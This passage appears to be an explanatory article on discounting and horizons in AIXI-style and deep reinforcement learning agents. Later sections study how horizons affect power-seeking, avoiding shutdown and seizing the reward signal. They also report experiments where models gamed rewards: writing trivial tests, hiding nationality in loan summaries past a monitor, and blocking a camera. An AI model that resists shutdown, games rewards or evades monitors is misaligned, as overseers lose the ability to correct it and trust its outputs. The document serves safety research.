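The claim has some basis, because Hutter's original formula ends with a maximum and a sum for cycle m_k, so it needs a last cycle. With an infinite horizon, we have to replace the formula with the limit of the values for longer and longer searches. This fails under equal weights, as in the case of the agent that works for ever and never takes its holiday. But if the weights have a finite sum, the limit is the value of an actual best policy.

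### Which discount functions qualify

The result for recursive AIXI requires weights that are never negative, have a finite sum and are lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate each weight from below. The rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the sets of actions and percepts must be finite. Geometric, power and subgeometric discounting qualify, as does a fixed lifetime, but equal weights without an end date do not because their sum is infinite.

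The universal discount 2^(−K(t)) also qualifies, although no program can compute it. Its weights have a finite sum, and they are lower semicomputable: a program can approximate K(t) from above, and therefore the weights from below. Leike assumes a computable discount function in most of his thesis, but the lemma behind this result requires only a lower semicomputable one. So by this measure, an agent with the universal discount is no harder to approximate than AIXI with geometric discounting, even though its effective horizon outgrows every computable bound.

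AIμ loses its advantage under the universal discount because its computable approximation needs a safe point at which to cut off the search, and no program can calculate one. The general theorems still apply, but they only place the nearly optimal agent in Δ2 and the exact one in Δ3, the same bounds as for AIXI. Even computable weights can cause this problem if their sum is incomputable. Suppose the weight of cycle t is the sum of 2^(−n) over all n ≤ t for which program n halts after exactly t steps. A program can compute each weight, but computing how much weight remains would solve the halting problem for these programs.

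The length of the horizon matters more if the agent also has to learn. Leike and Hutter construct a limit-computable version of BayesExp, an agent that explores whenever it expects to gain more information than a threshold ε_t. They prove that this version is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, provided that ε_t is computable and the horizon meets the same condition as for the original BayesExp. Geometric discounting meets this condition, but power discounting does not.

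The exploring part of this agent looks only a finite number of cycles ahead. Expected information, unlike a sum of nonnegative rewards, can fall as the agent looks further ahead, so the argument used for rewards over an infinite horizon does not apply. With an infinite discounted horizon, Leike and Hutter's bound for nearly optimal exploration rises from Δ2 to Δ3.

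## What do the discount functions do in agents that have been built?

Researchers have built approximations of AIXI and AIμ that plan by searching a few cycles ahead. The depth of the search acts as a horizon, whatever discount function the program uses. Some of these programs have been short-sighted and others have postponed a reward endlessly, but not always at the parameter values the formulas predict. In deep reinforcement learning, designers use discounting mainly to help a program learn, so benchmark scores are little evidence of what a universal agent should value.

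### Searching a sample of the future

Exact expectimax considers every possible future, which is feasible only for very short horizons. Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of each action from a sample of futures instead. The program stores the histories it has tried in a tree. In each simulation it starts from the present and repeatedly chooses the action a with the highest value of

(average total reward after a, scaled to between 0 and 1) + C · √(ln T(h) / T(ha)),

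where T(h) counts the simulations that reached history h, and T(ha) counts those that then tried a. The second term favours actions that the program has rarely tried, and the constant C determines how strongly. A model of the environment supplies a random observation and reward after each action. When the simulation leaves the tree, the program adds a new history to it and chooses the remaining actions by a simple rule, often at random, until it reaches a fixed depth m. It then updates the averages along the path. When time runs out, it takes the action with the highest average. With enough simulations, the averages approach the exact expectimax values for depth m.

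In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) used this method to build the first practical program modelled directly on AIXI. They replaced AIXI's mixture of all programs with a mixture of simple models that predict each bit of a percept from the bits just before it. They write that AIXI could plan over its whole remaining lifetime. Their program could not search that far, even by sampling, so it always searched to the same depth, the largest their computing power allowed.

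| Environment | Search depth | Main reward |
|---|---|---|
| Three-card poker | 2 | chips won in the round |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent | 4 | 1 for a win |
| Pac-Man with a limited view | 4 | 10 for each food pellet, 100 for clearing the maze |
| Maze with cheese | 8 | 10 for reaching the cheese |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 2 for a win |
| 4 × 4 grid | 12 | 1 for reaching a corner |

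The program gives all rewards within the search depth equal weight, so it has a receding horizon and is time-inconsistent. This probably does little harm in these environments because none of them offers a larger reward for waiting. In the 4 × 4 grid, for example, the agent moves to a random cell after each reward, so a faster route leaves more of the 12 cycles for earning another one. A short search can still miss an important reward. The Pac-Man agent cannot consider the 100 points for clearing the maze until it is within four moves of finishing, and relies until then on the points for single pellets.

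An agent that looks only a few cycles ahead explores too little, so Veness and colleagues made the program take random actions while it was learning. In Pac-Man, almost all its actions were random at first, and that share took about 69,000 cycles to halve.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a program that runs several universal agents in a web browser. It has separate settings for the discount function and the search depth, and rewards beyond the search depth get no weight. This cut-off matters in one demonstration, where an agent with a search depth of 6 looks for a source of reward in a grid. One tile would let the agent change its own percepts so that every one gives the maximum reward. The agent explores normally until this tile is within six steps, and then goes straight to it.

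### A loop with a delayed reward

Lamont and colleagues added general discount functions to the same software and tested them on AIμ. In each cycle, the agent can take a reward of 4 or take a step around a loop that gives no reward for five steps and 1000 on the sixth. If it takes the 4 partway round, it has to start the loop again. The search depth was 10 for geometric and hyperbolic discounting and 7 for power discounting, and each run lasted 200 cycles. The researchers counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the plan the agent had made one cycle earlier.

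| Discounting | Behaviour | Total reward | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ from 0.1 to 0.4 | always takes the 4 | 792 | 0 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.5 | switches erratically | not given | 0 |
| Geometric, γ from 0.6 to 1 | always follows the loop | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, κ from 1 to 1.6 | always takes the 4 | 792 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | takes the 4 and plans to start the loop next | 792 | 200 |
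| Hyperbolic, κ from 2 to 3 | always follows the loop | 33,000 | 0 |
| Power, β = 1.01 | takes the 4 for about 100 cycles, later follows the loop | 15,412 | 0 |

The geometric agents became more far-sighted as γ rose, as expected, but they switched to the loop at a higher γ than an exact agent should need. If the large reward arrives on the sixth step, an exact agent should prefer the loop for any γ above about 0.36. Lamont and colleagues write that the search must have a depth of at least 7 to find the reward, so the reward may be seven steps away in their program. That would raise the threshold to about 0.44.

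They suggest that the agent with γ = 0.5 was erratic because the two policies had nearly the same value, but inaccurate sampling is the more likely cause. With six steps, the loop is worth about 31 and always taking the 4 is worth 8. Even with seven steps, the loop is worth almost twice as much. After the first step around the loop, a simulation that chooses at random has only a 1 in 32 chance of making the next five steps correctly, so the average for starting the loop is far too low until the program has explored that part of the tree.

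The run with γ = 1 shows the effect of the search depth. With equal weights and a depth of 10, starting the loop now earns one reward of 1,000 and four rewards of 4, or 1,016 in total. Waiting up to four cycles earns the same total, so the agent has no reason to start now rather than later. It did start at once, but an exact agent that broke the tie the other way would wait forever.

### The hyperbolic results do not match the formula

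At κ = 1.8, the agent planned in every cycle to take the reward of 4 now, start the loop in the next cycle and follow it to the large reward, but it never started the loop. This shows endless postponement in a running program, although the paper's formula does not predict it at this value of κ.

Lamont and colleagues state the usual hyperbolic weights, with β = 1. The plans of starting now and starting in the next cycle differ only in the rewards of the current cycle and of the two cycles in which the 1000 might arrive. Starting now is better if

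1000/(1 + 5κ) + 4/(1 + 6κ) > 4 + 1000/(1 + 6κ),

which simplifies to κ < 8.13. The agent should therefore have started at once at every value they tested. The table gives the value of each plan over the ten cycles of the search.

| κ | Start now | Start next cycle | Always take the 4 | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 168.6 | 148.2 | 11.7 | always takes the 4 |
| 1.8 | 101.1 | 89.5 | 8.9 | plans to start next cycle |
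| 3 | 63.2 | 57.1 | 7.2 | follows the loop |
| 10 | 19.8 | 20.5 | 5.1 | not tested |

The reported effect of κ is also in the wrong direction. A larger κ lowers the weight of later rewards, so it should make the agent more short-sighted, but the agents in the experiment became more far-sighted as κ rose. Sampling errors are unlikely to explain this, because the loop has its largest advantage when κ is small. The code may have used a different formula from the paper's, but Lamont and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

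Under the stated formula, no value of κ makes always taking the 4 the best plan. An agent with κ above 8.13 would still take the 4 in every cycle, each time planning to start the loop in the next one. The experiment therefore found a kind of behaviour that hyperbolic weights can cause, but it is not reliable evidence of which weights cause it.

### A growing horizon that the search could not reach

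Lamont and colleagues found that the power-discounting agent took only the small reward for about 100 cycles. It then alternated between completing the loop and returning to the small reward, and by the end it followed the loop all the time. They attribute this change to a growing effective horizon. The agent's total of 15,412 means that it collected the large reward 15 times and the small one 103 times.

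The weights do not support this explanation. In cycle 1, with weights t^(−1.01), the first trip around the loop is worth about 164, while taking the reward of 4 for six cycles is worth about 10. An agent that planned exactly would follow the loop from the start. β would have to be about 100 for the weights alone to keep the agent at the small reward for 100 cycles.

With β = 1.01, the effective horizon is about 10^30 times the agent's age, so its discount weights did not make the agent short-sighted, even in cycle 1. But it searched only seven cycles ahead, and these had less than 3% of the total weight. A horizon growing beyond those seven cycles could not affect its choice.

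The search settings may have caused the change instead. The power weights shrink as the agent ages, and the estimated values shrink with them, but the constant C that controls exploration within the search stays the same. Lamont and colleagues had to lower C and use ten times as many simulations to keep this agent from acting erratically. As the values fell, the program would have tried unpromising actions more often and might have found the loop that way. Dividing the weights by the current cycle's weight would test this, because it would keep the values on a similar scale without changing an exact agent's preferences.

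### Discounting as an aid to learning

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to estimate the value of each action. With geometric discounting, it can learn from one step at a time, because the value of an action is its immediate reward plus γ times the value of what comes next. Moghimi, Coache and Ku explain in *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) that designers often adjust γ to keep training stable. If γ is too close to 1, random variation in distant rewards makes learning slow and unstable.

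Designers usually judge the program by its total score, without discounting. A universal agent's discount function is part of its goal, but in these programs it is a means of getting a high total score. If one discount function gives a higher score than another, it may be easier to learn with or better suited to the game, but this does not show that an ideal agent ought to value the future that way.

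The best γ also depends on the task. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a choice between a reward of 10 now and a path that brings nothing now, 50 in the next step and −50 in the one after. The path's rewards add up to 0, but its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², so an agent takes it if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent with a lower γ gives too little weight to the 50 to choose the path, and one with a higher γ gives enough weight to the later loss to avoid it.

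Simple agents were trained to collect 40 rewards from two clusters in a grid. When the clusters were compact, the best γ was 0.938, which corresponds to a quasi-horizon of 16 steps. When the rewards were more spread out, the best γ was 0.969, or 32 steps. In another task, where a large reward disappeared after a time limit, the best quasi-horizon was 128 steps.

### Learning many horizons at once

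One-step learning does not work directly with hyperbolic weights, because the factor between one step and the next changes with the delay. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, avoided this problem by writing the hyperbolic curve as a mixture of geometric ones. For κ = 1,

1/(1 + t) = ∫ γ^t dγ, with γ running from 0 to 1.

A program can therefore approximate the hyperbolic value by learning a separate value for each of a finite number of discount factors and adding these values with suitable weights.

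Fedus and colleagues first tested this in an environment with a single decision. The agent chooses a path, where path i is i² steps long and ends with a reward of i. Each trial has an unknown, constant risk of dying at each step, drawn from the exponential prior that leads to hyperbolic discounting. The hyperbolic program estimated the values of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best geometric one.

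The advantage depended on knowing the right prior. When the program assumed a κ half as large as the true one, its error rose to 0.814, worse than the best geometric program's. The test also couldn't reveal time inconsistency, because the agent never had a second decision in which to depart from its plan.

They then added the method to Rainbow, an established program for Atari video games, and the new version did better in 14 of 19 games. To find out why, they built another version that learned values for all the discount factors but used only one to choose its actions, and it did about equally well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning to predict rewards over several horizons, which may give the network a more useful representation of the game, rather than from acting on hyperbolic preferences.

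Samiei and colleagues let the program learn how to mix the discount factors. A small network sets the weights for each situation and learns to predict the total undiscounted reward. On three successive tasks, the program scored about as well as agents with the best single factor for each task. However, in five of the runs it gave more weight to poor factors on the third task. Samiei and colleagues tested the program only in small grids.

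### Does consistency raise the score?

Fedus and colleagues' hyperbolic program restarts its discount curve at every step, so it is time-inconsistent. Moghimi and colleagues corrected this by giving the program the number of steps since the game began and using it to reweight the mixture of discount factors. After t steps, a factor γ_i with initial weight w_i has weight proportional to w_i γ_i^t.

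Suppose the program uses only the factors 0.5 and 0.99, with equal weights at the start. After ten steps, the first weight has shrunk by a factof 1,024 and the second by only about 10%, so the program relies almost entirely on 0.99. It becomes more patient during the game, as a hyperbolic agent would if it measured all delays from the first step.

They trained this program on 50 Atari games with ten discount factors and κ = 0.05, running it three times per game. They compared its average score with those of four other programs.

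| Compared with | Knows the time? | Games in which the consistent program did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, restarts its curve | no | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Hyperbolic, restarts its curve | yes | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Learns ten factors, acts on the largest | no | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | no | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

The second row is the fairest test of the new weights, because both programs know the time. The consistent program still does better, but by much less than in the first row, so part of the original gain probably comes from knowing the time.

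The remaining gain may come from patience rather than consistency. At κ = 0.05, both programs initially give the next reward about 95% of the weight of the current one. After 100 steps, this has risen to about 99% for the consistent program but is still 95% for the one that restarts its discount curve. A more patient program has an advantage when the score is an undiscounted total.

The third row suggests that patience is not the whole explanation, since a program that always acts on the largest discount factor is even more patient and did worse. But that program had no access to the time, and Moghimi and colleagues did not report a version that did, so their results cannot separate the effects of consistency, patience and access to the time.

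## Do longer horizons give an agent more reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown?

Longer horizons usually do give an agent more reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown, because resources, influence and continued operation tend to require sacrifices now and bring benefits later. An agent whose horizon grows with age may have no reason to seek them at first but gain one later, even though its goal has not changed. Making the agent myopic can remove much of this incentive, but a myopic agent may still tamper with its reward if it can do so quickly.

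### An offer that pays off slowly

Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per cycle. In cycle k it has a single chance to give up that cycle's reward in return for an extra 0.025 in every later cycle, for example by spending the cycle on acquiring a faster computer. The investment costs 0.5 · γ_k and is worth 0.025 · Γ_(k+1), so the agent accepts if

Γ_(k+1)/γ_k > 0.5/0.025 = 20.

| Discounting | Γ_(k+1)/γ_k | When the agent accepts |
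|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ/(1 − γ) | always if γ is above 20/21, or about 0.952; otherwise never |
| Fixed lifetime m | m − k | while more than 20 cycles remain after the current one |
| Receding horizon H | H − 1 | always if H is above 21; otherwise never |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | k | after cycle 20 |

The agent with weights 1/(k(k+1)) refuses the offer before cycle 20, is indifferent in cycle 20 and accepts in any later cycle. Because its weights are time-consistent, it already plans in cycle 1 to refuse an offer in cycle 10, for example, and to accept one in cycle 30.

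If the agent can choose when to invest, it waits longer. Postponing the investment from cycle k to cycle k + 1 delays the cost of 0.5 but loses the first 0.025. Waiting is better as long as

0.525 · γ_(k+1) < 0.5 · γ_k,

which means that the next reward has less than 20/21 of the weight of the current one. With weights 1/(k(k+1)), this ratio is k/(k + 2), which reaches 20/21 in cycle 40. The agent therefore invests in cycle 40 or 41, which are equally good. With geometric weights the ratio is always γ, so the agent invests immediately or never.

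This makes early behaviour a poor guide to what the agent will do later. Someone who tests it during its first 19 cycles will see only refusals, and if the agent can choose when to invest, it will not do so during its first 39. It can start investing later without a fault in its program or a new goal, so early refusals do not show that it has no interest in resources. Repeating the test does not help if the tester restarts the agent's cycle count each time. Calculating Γ_(k+1)/γ_k for later cycles, or examining what the agent's policy prescribes for them, would be more informative.

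Examining the policy shows what the agent will do only if it keeps to its plans. For example, an agent with a receding horizon of 40 cycles plans in cycle 1 to refuse an offer in cycle 30, because its horizon includes only ten cycles after the offer. In cycle 30, its horizon includes 39 later cycles, so it accepts.

A longer horizon can also make an agent more restrained. Suppose the offer is reversed, so that the agent gains 0.5 now and loses 0.025 in every later cycle, perhaps because it cheats someone who then stops cooperating. The agent now accepts if the ratio is below 20, so it accepts with γ = 0.9 but not with γ = 0.99.

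### Paying to stay switched on

Even a very short horizon can give an agent a reason to avoid immediate shutdown. Martin and colleagues showed that death is equivalent to receiving no further reward. An agent that maximizes only its current reward will therefore avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from receiving that reward.

The horizon matters more when the shutdown is further in the future. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per cycle, and its owner will switch it off before cycle k + n. In cycle k, the agent can prevent this by giving up that cycle's reward. It does so if Γ_(k+n) is greater than γ_k, because each reward it would save is as large as the one it gives up.

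With γ = 0.95, the agent gives up reward to prevent a shutdown up to 58 cycles away, and with γ = 0.99 up to 458 cycles away. With weights 1/(k(k+1)), an agent in cycle k does so if the shutdown is less than k² cycles away, which means up to 99 cycles away in cycle 10 and up to 9,999 in cycle 100. An agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles has no reason to prevent a shutdown after cycle m.

### Power-seeking across many goals

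In these examples, resources and survival were useful by construction. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked whether they are useful for most goals. They study Markov decision processes with finitely many states, where each state has its own reward. They define an agent's power in a state s as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

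POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*_R is the total discounted reward of the best policy for R. The formula leaves out R(s) because the agent cannot affect the reward of the state it is already in. The factor in front turns the rest into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A terminal state, which the agent can never leave, then has a POWER of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. If the agent must instead return immediately after each visit to the other state, the first state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1, so a longer horizon doesn't always increase POWER.

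Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by taking a reward function and considering every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for every starting reward function, it is optimal in at least as many of these arrangements as the other action is.

Turner and colleagues' first result on optimal actions holds for every discount factor γ. Suppose the agent can go left or right, and the options on the right include a copy of every option on the left. Whenever a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes right strictly better. Right is therefore strictly better for at least as many reward functions as left. But the copy has to match the original step by step, including the delays, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments meet this condition.

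Their result on shutdown applies to more environments but assumes that the agent maximises its average reward, the limiting case γ = 1. This average depends only on where the agent ends up. If it can reach several states where it could stay for ever, most reward functions make some state other than shutdown the best place to end up. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour avoiding an immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

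We can see how much this depends on γ in a small example. Suppose every state again has a random reward between 0 and 1. The agent can shut down and receive the reward of the shutdown state for ever, or pass through 50 other states and then stay in the best of 99 final states. The first 50 cycles have a share 1 − γ^50 of the weight and an average reward of 1/2, while the best final state has an average reward of 0.99. The chance that shutdown is optimal is therefore

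1 − [(1 − γ^50) · 0.5 + γ^50 · 0.99] = 0.5 − 0.49 · γ^50.

| γ | Effective horizon in cycles | Chance that shutdown is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 14 | 46% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 20% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 3% |
| 1 (average reward) | no limit | 1% |

An agent with a short horizon has no general preference for shutdown here. The 99 final states are just too far in the future to matter to it.

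Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave for future work whether such actions also tend to be optimal there. An action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast to only 2/3, but northeast has a 2/3 probability of being optimal. Going north keeps one more final state within reach but is a detour for goals that don't involve that state.

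The theorems concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, so they do not apply directly to AIXI. They also count every redistribution of rewards equally, so we can infer little from them about a reward function that a designer has chosen with care. Turner and colleagues accept this, but note that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

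### Taking control of the reward

A second argument concerns how an agent learns what it should achieve. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that receives a large reward when people are satisfied with something in the world. From its rewards, the agent could infer that its goal is to bring about that state of the world, or that its goal is for people to send the reward. Both explanations fit everything the agent has seen, and Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the second. This gives the agent a reason to take control of the reward signal. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival.

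For AIXI the argument is more direct, because AIXI is defined to maximise its reward signal. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of an agent whose reward depends on which key someone presses on a computer. AIXI's mixture includes the hypothesis that the key press determines the reward, and this hypothesis should come to dominate because it is true. They write that if some plan would let AIXI take over the world and give itself the maximum reward, AIXI would find the plan and carry it out.

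That last step assumes that AIXI correctly predicts the results of a plan it has never tried. A bad prior could make this prediction wrong, but relying on such a mistake for safety would be unwise.

The argument also depends on the horizon. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per cycle by doing its job. It can instead spend n cycles without reward on seizing control of the signal, and then receive 1 in every cycle. This is worthwhile if

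Γ_(k+n)/Γ_k > 1/2,

which is true exactly when n is less than the effective horizon. An agent with γ = 0.95 would attempt a takeover that takes up to 13 cycles, and one with γ = 0.99 would accept up to 68. With weights 1/(k(k+1)), the limit is always just below the agent's age, so every takeover of finite length eventually becomes worthwhile.

Risk lowers these limits. If the attempt has a 60% chance of success and failure means no further reward, the agent with γ = 0.99 will spend at most 18 cycles on it. A higher current reward also lowers the limits. If the agent with γ = 0.99 already receives 0.99 per cycle, it has no reason to spend even one cycle on a takeover that is certain to succeed. With weights 1/(k(k+1)), however, an agent in cycle 1,000 would still spend up to ten.

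### A short horizon inside a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter propose BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent whose horizon ends before it could use any power it gained outside the sealed room where it runs. BoMAI works in episodes of m steps and maximises only the current episode's reward. The room contains its computer and a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.

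If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for each remaining step. BoMAI might persuade the operator to do something outside, but by then it has received every reward it tries to maximize. It also has no reason to change its discounting to constrain its later selves, because it gives no weight to later episodes.

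At the start of each episode, BoMAI either follows the best policy for the environment it considers most probable or lets a human mentor choose all its actions. It calls on the mentor with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, capped at 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability tends to zero and that BoMAI eventually gets at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the agent's prior includes the true environment and the mentor's true policy. Cohen and colleagues also expect BoMAI to do far better than the mentor, but this is speculation.

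The sealed room alone does not remove BoMAI's incentive to act outside it, because the computer stores the rewards of a finished episode in its memory, where someone could still change them. BoMAI might evaluate whether it could trick the operator into starting a process that later alters them. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, a model of the environment that outputs the stored reward predicts the same history as one that outputs the reward the operator gave.

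Cohen and colleagues address this through the prior. Each environment model is a program that alternates between two phases. During an episode, it can output observations and rewards but has limited memory. Between episodes, it can use unlimited memory but cannot output anything. This favours models in which the outside world stands still during an episode. To predict that an outside event would change the current reward, a program would have to simulate the outside world within the limited memory.

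Given a formal assumption about these programs, they prove that BoMAI eventually believes nothing it does outside can affect its reward. The proof applies only in the limit. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier version of the work, makes only informal claims about the period before that.

### Approval in place of foresight

BoMAI is far too demanding to run. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to systems that researchers can train. It addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers would reject. In a multi-step hack, two or more steps work together, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting the gap in monitoring.

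Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to maximise only

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent itself has γ = 0, or a horizon of one step. In the investment example, it would give up 0.5 now only if the overseer's approval were worth more than 0.5. It can therefore carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer.

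Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all its later situations and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its current situation and reward. That reward includes the overseer's approval, so a MONA agent may still try to mislead the overseer.

They tested the method in three environments, using the same rewards for ordinary training and for MONA. In the first environment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward depended on whether the tests were correct, and the second on how many of them the code passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which earned it a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better code. This pattern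 appeared across ten training runs for each method.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from its own summary. Nationality always predicted the right decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, and a monitor almost never objected. When a Welsh applicant had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the model described the finances favourably, but when an otherwise identical applicant was English, it stressed how little money was left.

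When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change. MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. The monitor had little effect on these results. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid the information.

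The third environment gives the clearest evidence about horizons because the researchers varied the horizon. An agent in a grid gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both, and the second reward offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. As the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera.

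When random errors were added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for good performance but too short for the hack. A designer would have to find that range without knowing in advance what the hack looks like.

### Objections to myopic agents

Myopia can make the agent less capable. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who could not see its value would not have approved it, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because of this loss of capability and because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

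An overseer could recover some of this ability by watching what happens before giving approval, but this brings back the original incentive. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because this led the copy to better decisions. If approval depends on the full outcome in the real environment, MONA becomes ordinary training. Even a forecast can cause trouble, because traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why.

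A short horizon also doesn't protect against a takeover that fits within it. If a single action can raise the current reward from 0.5 to 1 by changing the signal, an agent that counts only that reward will take it. In the programming environment, the model could cheat in one step by writing code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. BoMAI could try to deceive or pressure the operator in the room. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm, but they concede that nobody knows how small that is for a highly capable system.

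The most basic objection is that training an agent on short-term rewards does not guarantee short-term goals. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, meaning how the agent itself makes decisions. An agent gives up something in the present if it behaves well now to pursue another goal later, so a truly myopic agent should have less reason to do this. But the post argues that limiting the agent's time horizon still fails to rule out this behavior in several ways.

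*Non-myopia stories* describes an AI that is rewarded each evening for the stamps it collected that day. If the AI is built on a language model, it might collect stamps by imitating how a particular businessman would run a company, and take on his long-term ambitions along with his methods. The daily reward would not necessarily remove those ambitions, even though it does not require them.

This is a hypothetical case, and BoMAI avoids it by definition because it calculates the best policy for the current episode. The objection is harder to dismiss for trained systems. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method only removes the incentive that training creates, and that a model might pursue long-term hacks for other reasons. Their language-model experiments used episodes of only two steps, which is too short to show whether models would pursue such hacks in longer tasks.
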